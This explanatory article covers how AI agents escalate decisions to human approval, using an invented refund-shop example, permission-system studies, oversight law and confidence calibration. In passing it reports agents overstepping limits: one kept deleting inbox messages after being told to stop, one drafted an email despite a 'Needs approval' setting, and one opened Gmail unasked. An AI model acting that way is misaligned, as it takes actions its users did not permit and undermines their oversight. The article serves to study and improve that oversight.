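# When an AI agent should stop and ask: escalation to human approval

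## What an approval protocol does, step by step

In an approval protocol, an AI agent refers some of its decisions to a person and waits for an answer before it acts. Most agents in commercial use have some such stopping point, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems. Developers disagree about where to put these points and how much the agent may do between them.

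The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement to the 1970s and compare two current company definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"; Anthropic's is based on large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) directing their own processes and tool use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent more plainly as a software system, containing one or more AI models, that operates and takes actions in an environment. A tool is a function the agent can run, such as a database search or a payment, and a tool call is the model output that triggers it.

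When an AI agent acts, its errors can do harm before a person has a chance to catch them, which is mostly not the case when it only answers questions. If a chatbot misstates a shop's refund policy, the reader may notice the error before any money is lost. If an agent with access to the payment system makes the same error, it pays out the money without that check.

Ordinary software also moves money without asking anyone, but its programmers specified beforehand what it could do. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), explicit code limits what a conventional program normally does, whereas the actions an LLM-based agent might propose vary with context and include rare, unforeseen ones such as unsafe tool use and data leaks. Testing in advance cannot cover all of these, so some checking has to happen when the agent proposes an action.

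Developers also cannot count on users to step in at the right moment. Lassiter and Bent cite an experiment by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when a human needed to take over, and some hesitated to give the agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

### A refund agent

In this simple, invented example, an online shop's agent handles 1,000 customer refund requests in an eight-hour day. The *error cost*, or the cost of a wrong action, is $60 per wrong refund. A human review takes four minutes, and the *review cost*, which covers its time and delay, is $3.

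Reviewing every refund would take nearly 67 hours, more than eight people can do in a day, and would cost $3,000. Reviewing none would cost $60 for each mistake. If the reviewers miss nothing, the two options cost the same at 50 mistakes a day. Even then, 950 of the 1,000 reviews would only confirm correct refunds, so the shop has good reason to look for a way to review only the doubtful ones.

### One cycle

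A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back.

1. The agent works out what it would do. It reads the message, looks up the order and proposes a refund to the customer's card. No money moves yet.
2. The system compares the proposal with the shop's *standing rules*. A standing rule, which the shop sets in advance, allows, forbids or requires approval for a kind of action. This shop forbids refunds to any card other than the one that paid, and requires approval for refunds above $500. The kettle falls under neither rule.
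3. The system produces a *trust estimate*: the estimated probability that the proposed action is correct and is what the responsible person would want. The customer's photograph is blurred, and the estimate comes out at 88%.
4. The system compares 88% with the *threshold*, the trust estimate below which the agent must *escalate*, that is, hand the decision to a person instead of acting on it. Weighing a $3 review against a $60 error puts the threshold at 95% if the reviewer catches every mistake, so this refund is below it.
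5. At 97% the agent would simply have paid. At 88% it submits an *approval request*, which contains the proposed action, the grounds for it and what the person needs to decide.
6. The refund waits. A *gate*, a mechanism outside the agent, keeps the proposed action from running until someone approves it.
7. A clerk answers. On a yes the payment runs, and on a no the agent drops it.
8. The system records the proposal, the estimate, the answer and what happened.

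The rules come before the estimate so that a high estimate cannot override a prohibition. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version with no estimate, in which prohibitions apply first, then permissions let low-risk actions through, and whatever remains goes to a person. That works when few actions remain. A refund desk is a harder case, because a rule about amounts and cards does little to distinguish one refund from another among a thousand, and a person could be left with most of the day's work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists low confidence as a separate trigger for escalation, alongside sensitive data and irreversible operations.

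The gate sits outside the agent because an instruction in the agent's prompt to ask before paying works only as long as the agent follows it. Luo and Leon-Garcia place the check in a layer between the agents and their tools, where it intercepts designated actions regardless of what the agent produces. The layer can allow an action, block it, pass it to a human, or "sanitize" it, which means letting an altered version through, such as a refund reduced to the price of the order. Every route to the tool must pass through the layer, since an agent that also held a password to the shop's bank account could pay without being checked.

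Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran three sample applications on it, 50 times each, using a script in place of the human to approve every request. The runs are evidence that such a layer can pause an action and then resume it, but they didn't test whether a person would judge the requests well, which is the harder part of the problem.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the software escalates by registering the suspended work with whoever has the authority to decide, and it resumes only when that person responds. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for this sort of gate, adds a second check after the response. Approval changes the recorded state of the system, and the gate then releases the action only if it passes another evaluation under the same rules. If a colleague refunded the kettle by hand while the request was in the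 queue, and the shop has a rule against paying twice, the second check stops the payment even though the clerk has just approved it.

Trust estimates are *calibrated* when they match how often the agent is right, so that 90% of actions rated 90% likely to be right turn out to be right. The *escalation rate* is the share of the agent's actions that go to a person. If the agent escalates 100 of the day's 1,000 refunds, the rate is 10% and the reviews take 400 minutes. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. The shop cannot calculate this from its ordinary records, because a wrong refund that a clerk approved looks just like a right one, and customers seldom complain of being overpaid. It can measure the rate with *seeded cases*, which are known bad proposals that it mixes in with the real ones.

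The catch rate may also drop as requests pile up, because people pay less attention when they have to approve too often (*approval fatigue*). An *automatic reviewer*, a separate model that checks proposed actions before or instead of a person, can reduce their workload, but it can also be wrong.

### Approval and its neighbours

People use "human in the loop" for several arrangements that behave differently. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person never replies.

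| Arrangement | If nobody replies | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act | The action does not run | The agent holds the kettle refund until a clerk says yes |
| Time window for veto | The action runs when the window closes | The agent schedules the refund for 5 p.m. and tells a clerk, who can cancel it before then |
| Review afterwards | The action has already run | The agent pays, and a clerk goes through the day's refunds next morning |
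| Handing over the whole task | The task sits in someone's queue | The customer threatens to sue, and a clerk takes over the conversation |
| Asking for a missing fact | The agent cannot complete its proposal | The customer bought two kettles, and the agent asks which one cracked |

Approval and veto can put the same information before the same person, but they differ in what happens when that person isn't paying attention. If a clerk is at lunch, requiring approval delays some refunds, while relying on a veto lets the wrong ones through. Review afterwards makes sense where the shop can easily undo the action, which for a payment depends on whether the shop can get the money back.

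An approval step can unintentionally become a review after the fact. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns of prompts that arrive after the meaningful decision has been made. Suppose the refund agent emails the customer that her money is on its way, and only then asks the clerk to approve the refund. The payment hasn't gone out, but the clerk can now refuse it only by breaking the shop's promise.

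The same survey separates escalation from delegating a whole job to a person. In escalation, the agent keeps the task and the person supplies one decision. Delegation requires much more, including ways to recruit people, pay them and verify their work, and the survey found no general protocol for this among the systems it examined. It also warns that an agent able to hire people could get them to do things its own software prevents it from doing. A gate on the agent's tools would not stop this unless hiring also counted as a tool call.

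Asking for approval is most easily confused with asking for a fact, since both look like a question with buttons under it. *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for messages from agents to people, gives an example of both. An agent repairing a crashed service has written a fix but finds two configuration files and cannot tell which is in use. It asks Bob, the engineer responsible, who picks the production file, and the agent edits it. The agent then needs to restart the production servers, which the protocol lists as a critical action, so it suspends itself until Bob gives permission.

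The example is simpler than a real case would be. The agent changed a production file based on Bob's answer to a question about which file was in use. This does no harm because the change takes effect only after a restart, which has its own permission request. At the refund desk, there might be no second step. A clerk who answers "the blue kettle" has only said which kettle broke, so the agent still has to put the refund through the rules, the estimate and, if needed, the gate.

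### Levels of automation

The distinction between approving and vetoing goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlling underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The report included a ten-level scale, from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything. In his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explained that the scale was a response to the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not.

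*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) gives a shorter, nine-level version of the scale for air traffic controllers. At level 4, the computer recommends one way to do the task. Level 5 requires approval before the act, so the computer "executes that recommendation when and if the human approves". Level 6 is the veto window, in which the computer "allows a restricted time for human veto prior to automatic execution". At level 7 it acts and then always informs the human, and at level 8 it informs the human only on request. Sheridan doubts whether a person busy with something else has time to respond to a controller warning system, since they must drop what they are doing, understand the situation and decide what to do. The same doubt applies to the veto window.

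Critics objected that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, but according to the textbook, the scale in the 1978 report was never meant to. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens came closer to giving guidance in their 2000 paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. They proposed that designers first consider how a level affects the people involved, including their workload and their tendency to over-rely on the machine, and then consider how reliable the automation is and what consequences its errors have. In their model, the refund agent is highly automated in the first two functions even when a clerk makes the final decision, so the clerk judges the case from material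 that the agent selected.

Feng and colleagues adapted the idea to AI agents by defining five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's role. From lowest to highest, the roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a simple one that runs calculations unsupervised all day. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

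Their "approver" is at level 4 of 5, relatively higher than level 5 on Sheridan's 9- or 10-level scale, because the approver sees only some of the actions. At Sheridan's level 5, every recommendation needs human approval. A protocol with a threshold moves between his levels from one action to the next. The kettle refund, at 88%, waits for approval at level 5. At 97%, it would have run without approval at level 8, with a record available to anyone who asked.

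## Actions that need approval however sure the agent is

An agent can have all its facts right and still lack permission to act. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer back for the cracked kettle and adds a $20 voucher as an apology. The customer is pleased, and the shop's manager would probably have agreed if asked, but nobody at the shop has authorized the agent to give out vouchers. A trust estimate of 98% means the manager would very likely say yes, but the agent still doesn't have the manager's approval. If it acts as though it does, the shop will find out about the vouchers only from its accounts.

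Developers who work with coding agents face the same gap. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. The refund agent may be able to issue vouchers only because the tool someone connected for refunds also issues vouchers.

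Confidence is also a poor guide to rare and expensive actions. Suppose the agent notices several complaints about the kettle and proposes to email the 300 other buyers about a fault. If the warning is mistaken and needless returns cost the shop $20 per buyer, the error costs $6,000. If a review costs $3, the agent should skip it only when it is at least 99.95% sure, which allows one mistaken email in 2,000. The shop might send two such emails a year, too few to ever check whether a 99.95% estimate was calibrated. It is easier to decide in advance that a person must approve every mass email.

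Sometimes a fraudster tries to make the agent more confident, for example with a well-forged photograph that makes a false claim look certain. The shop's rule against paying any card except the original one still limits what the fraudster can gain, because it applies however convincing the story is.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

The shop can sort the agent's possible actions before the agent starts work, so that nothing depends on the agent noticing in the moment that an action is serious. Four questions do most of the sorting:

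1. Did anyone ask for this? An action is in scope if the shop's instructions and the customer's request call for it, or if the agent cannot complete the request without it.
2. How much could the shop or the customer lose in a bad case?
3. Can the shop undo the action, and at what price?
4. Does it affect people outside the exchange, who have agreed to nothing and may have no way to object?

The agent needs approval for any action that nobody asked for. It also needs approval for a requested action if the possible loss is large, or if the action affects outsiders and the shop cannot undo it. The shop forbids actions that no clerk should be able to approve. It always allows actions that do no harm even when they are mistaken, and uses the trust estimate to decide the rest.

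| Proposed action | Asked for? | Possible loss | Can the shop undo it? | Others affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Yes | Almost none | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Allow |
| Refund the kettle to the card that paid | Yes | $60 | Only if the customer cooperates | Nobody | Trust estimate |
| Refund a $900 sofa to the card that paid | Yes | Over $900 | Only if the customer cooperates | Nobody | Ask |
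| Refund the kettle to a different card | By the customer, against the shop's instructions | $60, and more once fraudsters learn that it works | Hardly ever | Perhaps the real cardholder | Never |
| Add a $20 voucher | No | $20 | Until the customer spends it | Nobody | Ask |
| Warn 300 other buyers of a fault | No | $6,000 | No | 300 customers and the manufacturer | Ask |

The ordinary kettle refund is hard to undo, but the trust estimate still decides whether it needs approval. If every action that is hard to undo required approval, a clerk would have to review every refund, and the shop would be back to 67 hours of reviewing a day. The voucher could change category even if the agent stays the same. After the manager has approved ten of them, the shop may as well decide that vouchers up to $20 are part of the agent's job.

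Practitioners judge requests by similar criteria. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear bounds, 67.3% were less willing when a request did not fit the task, and 69.2% were less willing when the agent wanted to delete files. Nearly all (98.1%) were more comfortable with read-only access, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, so an action is not harmless just because it is read-only. Looking up one order is fine, but searching a customer's private messages may not be. These answers are self-reported, and 20.6% of the same respondents said that they approve requests by default.

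### Standing rules

The table's last column gives the shop three kinds of standing rule: "allow", "ask" and "never". An "allow" or "never" rule decides a case in advance, while an "ask" rule only determines who will decide it later.

Who should write the rules depends on whom the agent serves, and a personal assistant needs rules from its user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) distinguishes product-level rules, which are the same for everyone who uses an agent, from user-level rules, which each user sets. A product-level rule might stop an agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. That rule would obstruct a traveller who books through a specialist service, and it would be too lax for one who never wants to share the details.

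At the refund desk, though, the user is the customer, who would allow every refund. Michael and Roesner recognise this exception. They say a customer service agent has to serve people with conflicting aims, and no single user's wishes should determine what it may do. They cite a report that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. In the shop, the manager should write the rules, subject to the law and the payment company's requirements. The clerk answers approval requests but cannot change the rules.

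The approval gate, not the prompt, has to enforce these rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it deleted messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

Rules can conflict. Suppose the shop allows all refunds under $20 but never allows refunds to a new card, and a customer asks for $15 on a new card. In the gate that Yan built, the strictest matching rule wins, so "never" overrides "ask", and "ask" overrides "allow". The agent therefore refuses the refund. This order is safe, but it leaves no room for exceptions. If the customer's bank really has closed her old account, an authorized member of staff has to pay her another way.

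When an action matches no rule, Yan's gate refers it to a person. At the refund desk, that would include most ordinary refunds, so the shop needs to separate the actions it has deliberately left to the trust estimate from the ones nobody thought of. It could list the actions it leaves to the estimate (here, refunds of up to $500 to the card used for payment) and require approval for any action that isn't on any list.

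The gate must also identify which rule applies. Yan used a language model to label tools as spending, sending, deleting and so on from their names and descriptions. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each kind of action, the gate failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. When Yan sent low-confidence labels to a person, missed blocks fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It also ignores the details of each call, so a $15 refund and a $900 one get the same label. A shop with a dozen tools can have a programmer label them and write the limits into code.

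### What current permission systems offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that let users set an agent's permissions. They found three recurring aims. Twelve systems try to spare users effort, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting what the user would want. Eleven state their rules in a formal notation precise enough for mathematical analysis. Twelve enforce rules "deterministically", meaning that ordinary code or the user, not an AI model, decides whether an action complies.

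No system fully achieves all three. Plain-language rules are easy to write, but another model usually has to interpret them and can misread them. Michael and Roesner think the combination is feasible, since several systems already manage two of the three. They also found that only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Lacking that option would be inconvenient at the refund desk, where the manager will want to adjust the $500 limit.

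In May and June 2026 they also tried five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT and ChatGPT agent mode. These tended either to ask for approval frequently or to rely on an automatic reviewer that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

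Claude's chatbot had settings much like the three standing rules: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. When Michael and Roesner asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. An unsent draft does little harm, but a setting called "Needs approval" ought to mean that a person approves. Codex was more open about approving actions without a person. Its automatic reviewer was off by default, although users could only switch it on for all tools at once.

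Michael and Roesner could test these products only from the outside, and companies change them often, so particular settings may already be different.

### When users write their own rules

In August 2026, Yan tested whether people would protect themselves better by writing rules in advance. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, built around a trip. The day's goals required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for. In those 7, the assistant proposed to call the airport, add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, post publicly about the trip, permanently delete an old timesheet, read recent bank transactions and read private messages.

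Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, an automatic reviewer had already approved 8 actions, and 44 people decided the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones. In the third, 35 people first set a rule of allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fit none of these kinds and ran automatically.

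| | Approval of each action | Automatic reviewer first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person, all actions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences in the actions and their order, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They let through about 1.4 more overreaching actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automatic reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time.

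Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", which left the decision to a person, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Across the 35 participants, there were 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to approval requests, and participants approved 133. So of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

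For private-data actions, 23 of the 35 participants understandably chose "ask" rather than "never". All of these actions in the simulated day were overreach, so a ban would have blocked nothing the participants needed, but they had no way of knowing that when they chose. Elsewhere, "never" rules did block 11 actions that the day's goals required.

The rule-writers' high approval rate is harder to explain. Selection accounts for part of this, because people who had banned a kind of action never saw requests for it, which left those requests to more permissive people. But selection alone cannot explain why the 133 approvals make up 54% of all 245 overreaching actions, including those the rules had already settled, when people who were asked about each action approved 40%. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel protected by them, but Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, and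 the three designs differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

Not every approval is a mistake, because Yan counted an action as overreach if nobody had asked for it, and people often want things they did not ask for. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport, which does not look like a failure of oversight. Approvals that conflicted with participants' earlier answers are more worrying. Before the task, participants had said how an assistant should handle various examples. The rule-writers later received 56 requests for overreaching actions that matched an example to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have approved the requests without much thought.

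The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and put no real money or private data at risk, so it is weak evidence about how people would act over months with their own accounts. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then added more to the rule-writing group alone to even out the numbers. Among the 94 randomly assigned participants, the gap with approval of each action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

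Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, which suggests that a company should not judge its permission settings by asking users whether they feel in control. Yan recommends showing people, before they choose "ask", how many decisions they will have to make, and offering narrower rules based on their past answers. If someone keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could suggest allowing those messages while still asking about new recipients. Similarly, the refund desk could replace a rule to ask about all vouchers with one that allows vouchers up to $20 for damaged goods.

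### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal duty of human oversight. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, providers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, but overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

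Article 14 of the AI Act specifies an approval step only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

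None of this applies yet, because an amending law dated 8 July 2026 (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Annex III does not mention customer refunds, so the shop's agent would probably fall outside Article 14 even once the rules apply.

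Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied to ordinary businesses since 2018. As originally adopted, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Cutting off someone's credit could be significant enough to count, though refusing a refund on a kettle may not be. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

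Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply if a clerk simply accepts whatever the agent proposes. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Similar reasoning might apply to an agent's proposals. The law firm DLA Piper thinks the AI Act and data protection law are converging on the same practical expectations, and it advises companies to record and analyse when people override the system.

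Singapore's guidance comes closest to describing an approval protocol. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to require human approval at defined checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. One of its examples is a payment above a predefined amount, as in the refund desk's $500 rule. It also recommends monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. The framework is non-binding, as Conventus Law notes, and the government was already revising its approach for more autonomous agents in October 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

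### Do oversight duties work?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, or require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Research suggests that people are bad at this. They defer to the algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because having a human in the process makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for errors from the agency and the vendor to the official.

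As a remedy, Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

Article 14 only partly answers this criticism. It requires oversight to be effective and names automation bias, but it asks only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of the bias, and awareness may not change what they do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address a requirement like Article 14's, and adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific duties.

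There is still a good case for such duties, because even imperfect reviewers stop some overreach. In Yan's experiment, the people who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, all of which would have run without a reviewer. A duty to provide human intervention also gives a customer someone to complain to who can reverse the decision.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where an official may well know less than the algorithm. But the manager gets to decide whether the shop gives away vouchers. The case for mandatory approval is therefore strongest when the doubt is about permission, and weaker when it is about facts, as with the $900 sofa, where the clerk has to judge from a photograph whether the damage is real.

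The shop can apply Green's test to that kind of approval itself by planting forged claims among the large refund requests before it relies on the $500 rule. If clerks approve half of the forged claims, the rule prevents only half of the losses from fraud, and the shop may need a second check, such as asking for the sofa back before it pays.

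## Estimating how likely the agent is to be right

Under the shop's rules, ordinary refunds depend on the trust estimate, which was 88% for the kettle. The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask the model how sure it is. The shop could also use the model's internal probabilities, repeat the question and compare the answers, have a second model check the proposal, or train a predictor on past mistakes. Any of these methods can mislead, so the shop has to compare the estimates with what turned out to be true.

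### Calibration

Suppose that before the launch the shop runs the agent on 500 past requests, and experienced clerks check every decision it proposes.

| Agent's estimate | Average estimate | Decisions checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% or more | 99% | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| 95% to 97% | 96% | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| 85% to 94% | 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Below 85% | 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% |

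The estimates are calibrated in the first row and too high in the others. A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the estimate and the share correct, weighted by the number of cases in each row. Here it is only 1.6 percentage points because most refunds are easy, but the gap in the last row is 15 points.

To recalibrate, the shop replaces each estimate with the share of cases in its row that the agent got right. The kettle's 88% becomes 80%. A refund rated 97%, which the agent would have paid without asking, becomes 92% and falls below the 95% threshold. But the second row has only 50 cases, so the true share could plausibly be between 81% and 97%. The shop should check more refunds of this kind before it relies on the correction.

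*Platt scaling* avoids the jumps between rows by fitting one S-shaped curve to all the checked cases. The corrected estimate is 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), where s is the original score, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve best fit those cases.

The record becomes harder to keep once the agent is live. Clerks then see only the refunds below the threshold, so the shop learns nothing about the ones above it unless it also sends clerks a random sample of those. Clerks also have to check carefully, because a wrong refund they approve counts as correct in the table.

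Recalibration also cannot make a bad signal informative. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an estimator can be perfectly calibrated by giving every case the average success rate. At the shop, every refund would be rated 96%, which is accurate on average but doesn't help the shop choose which refunds to review. AUROC measures how well the estimates rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

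A model can be fairly good at ranking problems by how likely it is to solve them and still be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that were valid and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 (10.3%). Its estimates still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. With a long enough record of estimates and outcomes, recalibration could turn estimates like these into usable probabilities.

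### Asking the model

The agent can end each proposal with a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the proposal is to be right. This adds a few words of output and works with any model, including those available only as an online service.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models this way on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer, at 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and honestly stating 25%. So the quality of stated confidence depends heavily on the model.

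How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the task. In Michael, BenShushan and colleagues' *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 11 mostly older models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability of being right was 9.6%. In an agent that handles refunds, this pattern would make confidence scores for doubtful cases closer to those for safe ones.

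DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, inferred models' confidence from how often they escalated. They gave eight models cases where the decision or outcome was already known, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. They first told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on that kind of case, and recorded how often the model escalated at each level. Then they withheld the figure and measured the escalation rate again. If a model escalated as often as it had when told "85%", they took 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy.

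In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), the model was overconfident. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on judging whether Wikipedia comments were toxic. The method assumes that a model responds to its own uncertainty as it does to a figure in the prompt, which may not hold. Still, the GPT-5-mini result is a good reason for the shop to keep separate calibration tables for different types of case, such as damaged goods and late deliveries.

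### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for each candidate. Averaging the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities gives a score, which *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) describes as a measure of how unexpected the output was, given the model's own probabilities. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that companies often do not provide them for their best models.

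The score's main weakness is that it depends on wording. In an example from Lin and colleagues, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. The shop can reduce this problem by making the agent answer with a single digit, 1 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse", and using the probability of that digit as the score.

A second problem is that training a model to be a useful assistant significantly degrades the calibration of its token probabilities, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). These probabilities tend to be well calibrated before that, when the model has only learned to predict text. After the later training, the model's stated confidence can be a better guide than its token probabilities. In one Qwen model that *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) examined, wrong lines of reasoning even ended with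 higher token confidence than right ones.

### Agreement among repeated samples

The system can also run the agent several times on the same request and count how often it reaches the same decision. If nine runs out of ten propose a refund, the score is 90%. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, but may still cost far less than the $3 review.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested a less compute-intensive variant on a small model, rewording the prompt and checking whether the answer changed. The resulting score separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). But the method took 4.32 times as many model calls and changed no task's outcome, because the only response to low agreement was another attempt by the same model. An approval protocol should benefit more from a good ranking because it sends doubtful cases to a clerk, who may know more than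 the model.

Agreement between runs can be misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the agent reads "within 30 days of delivery" as "within 30 days of purchase", all ten runs will probably refuse the same valid claim. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) drew fifteen answers to each question. A method based on disagreement detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for errors that all fifteen answers shared was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

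Such errors can be common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers for each run of a question. When at least 80% of the largest model's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may do much better on these questions. In a smaller, exploratory check, Ding found that two Claude models shared wrong answers with the GPT models more often than chance would explain. Checking an answer with a second company's model therefore gives less independent confirmation than it seems to.

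### A second model's check

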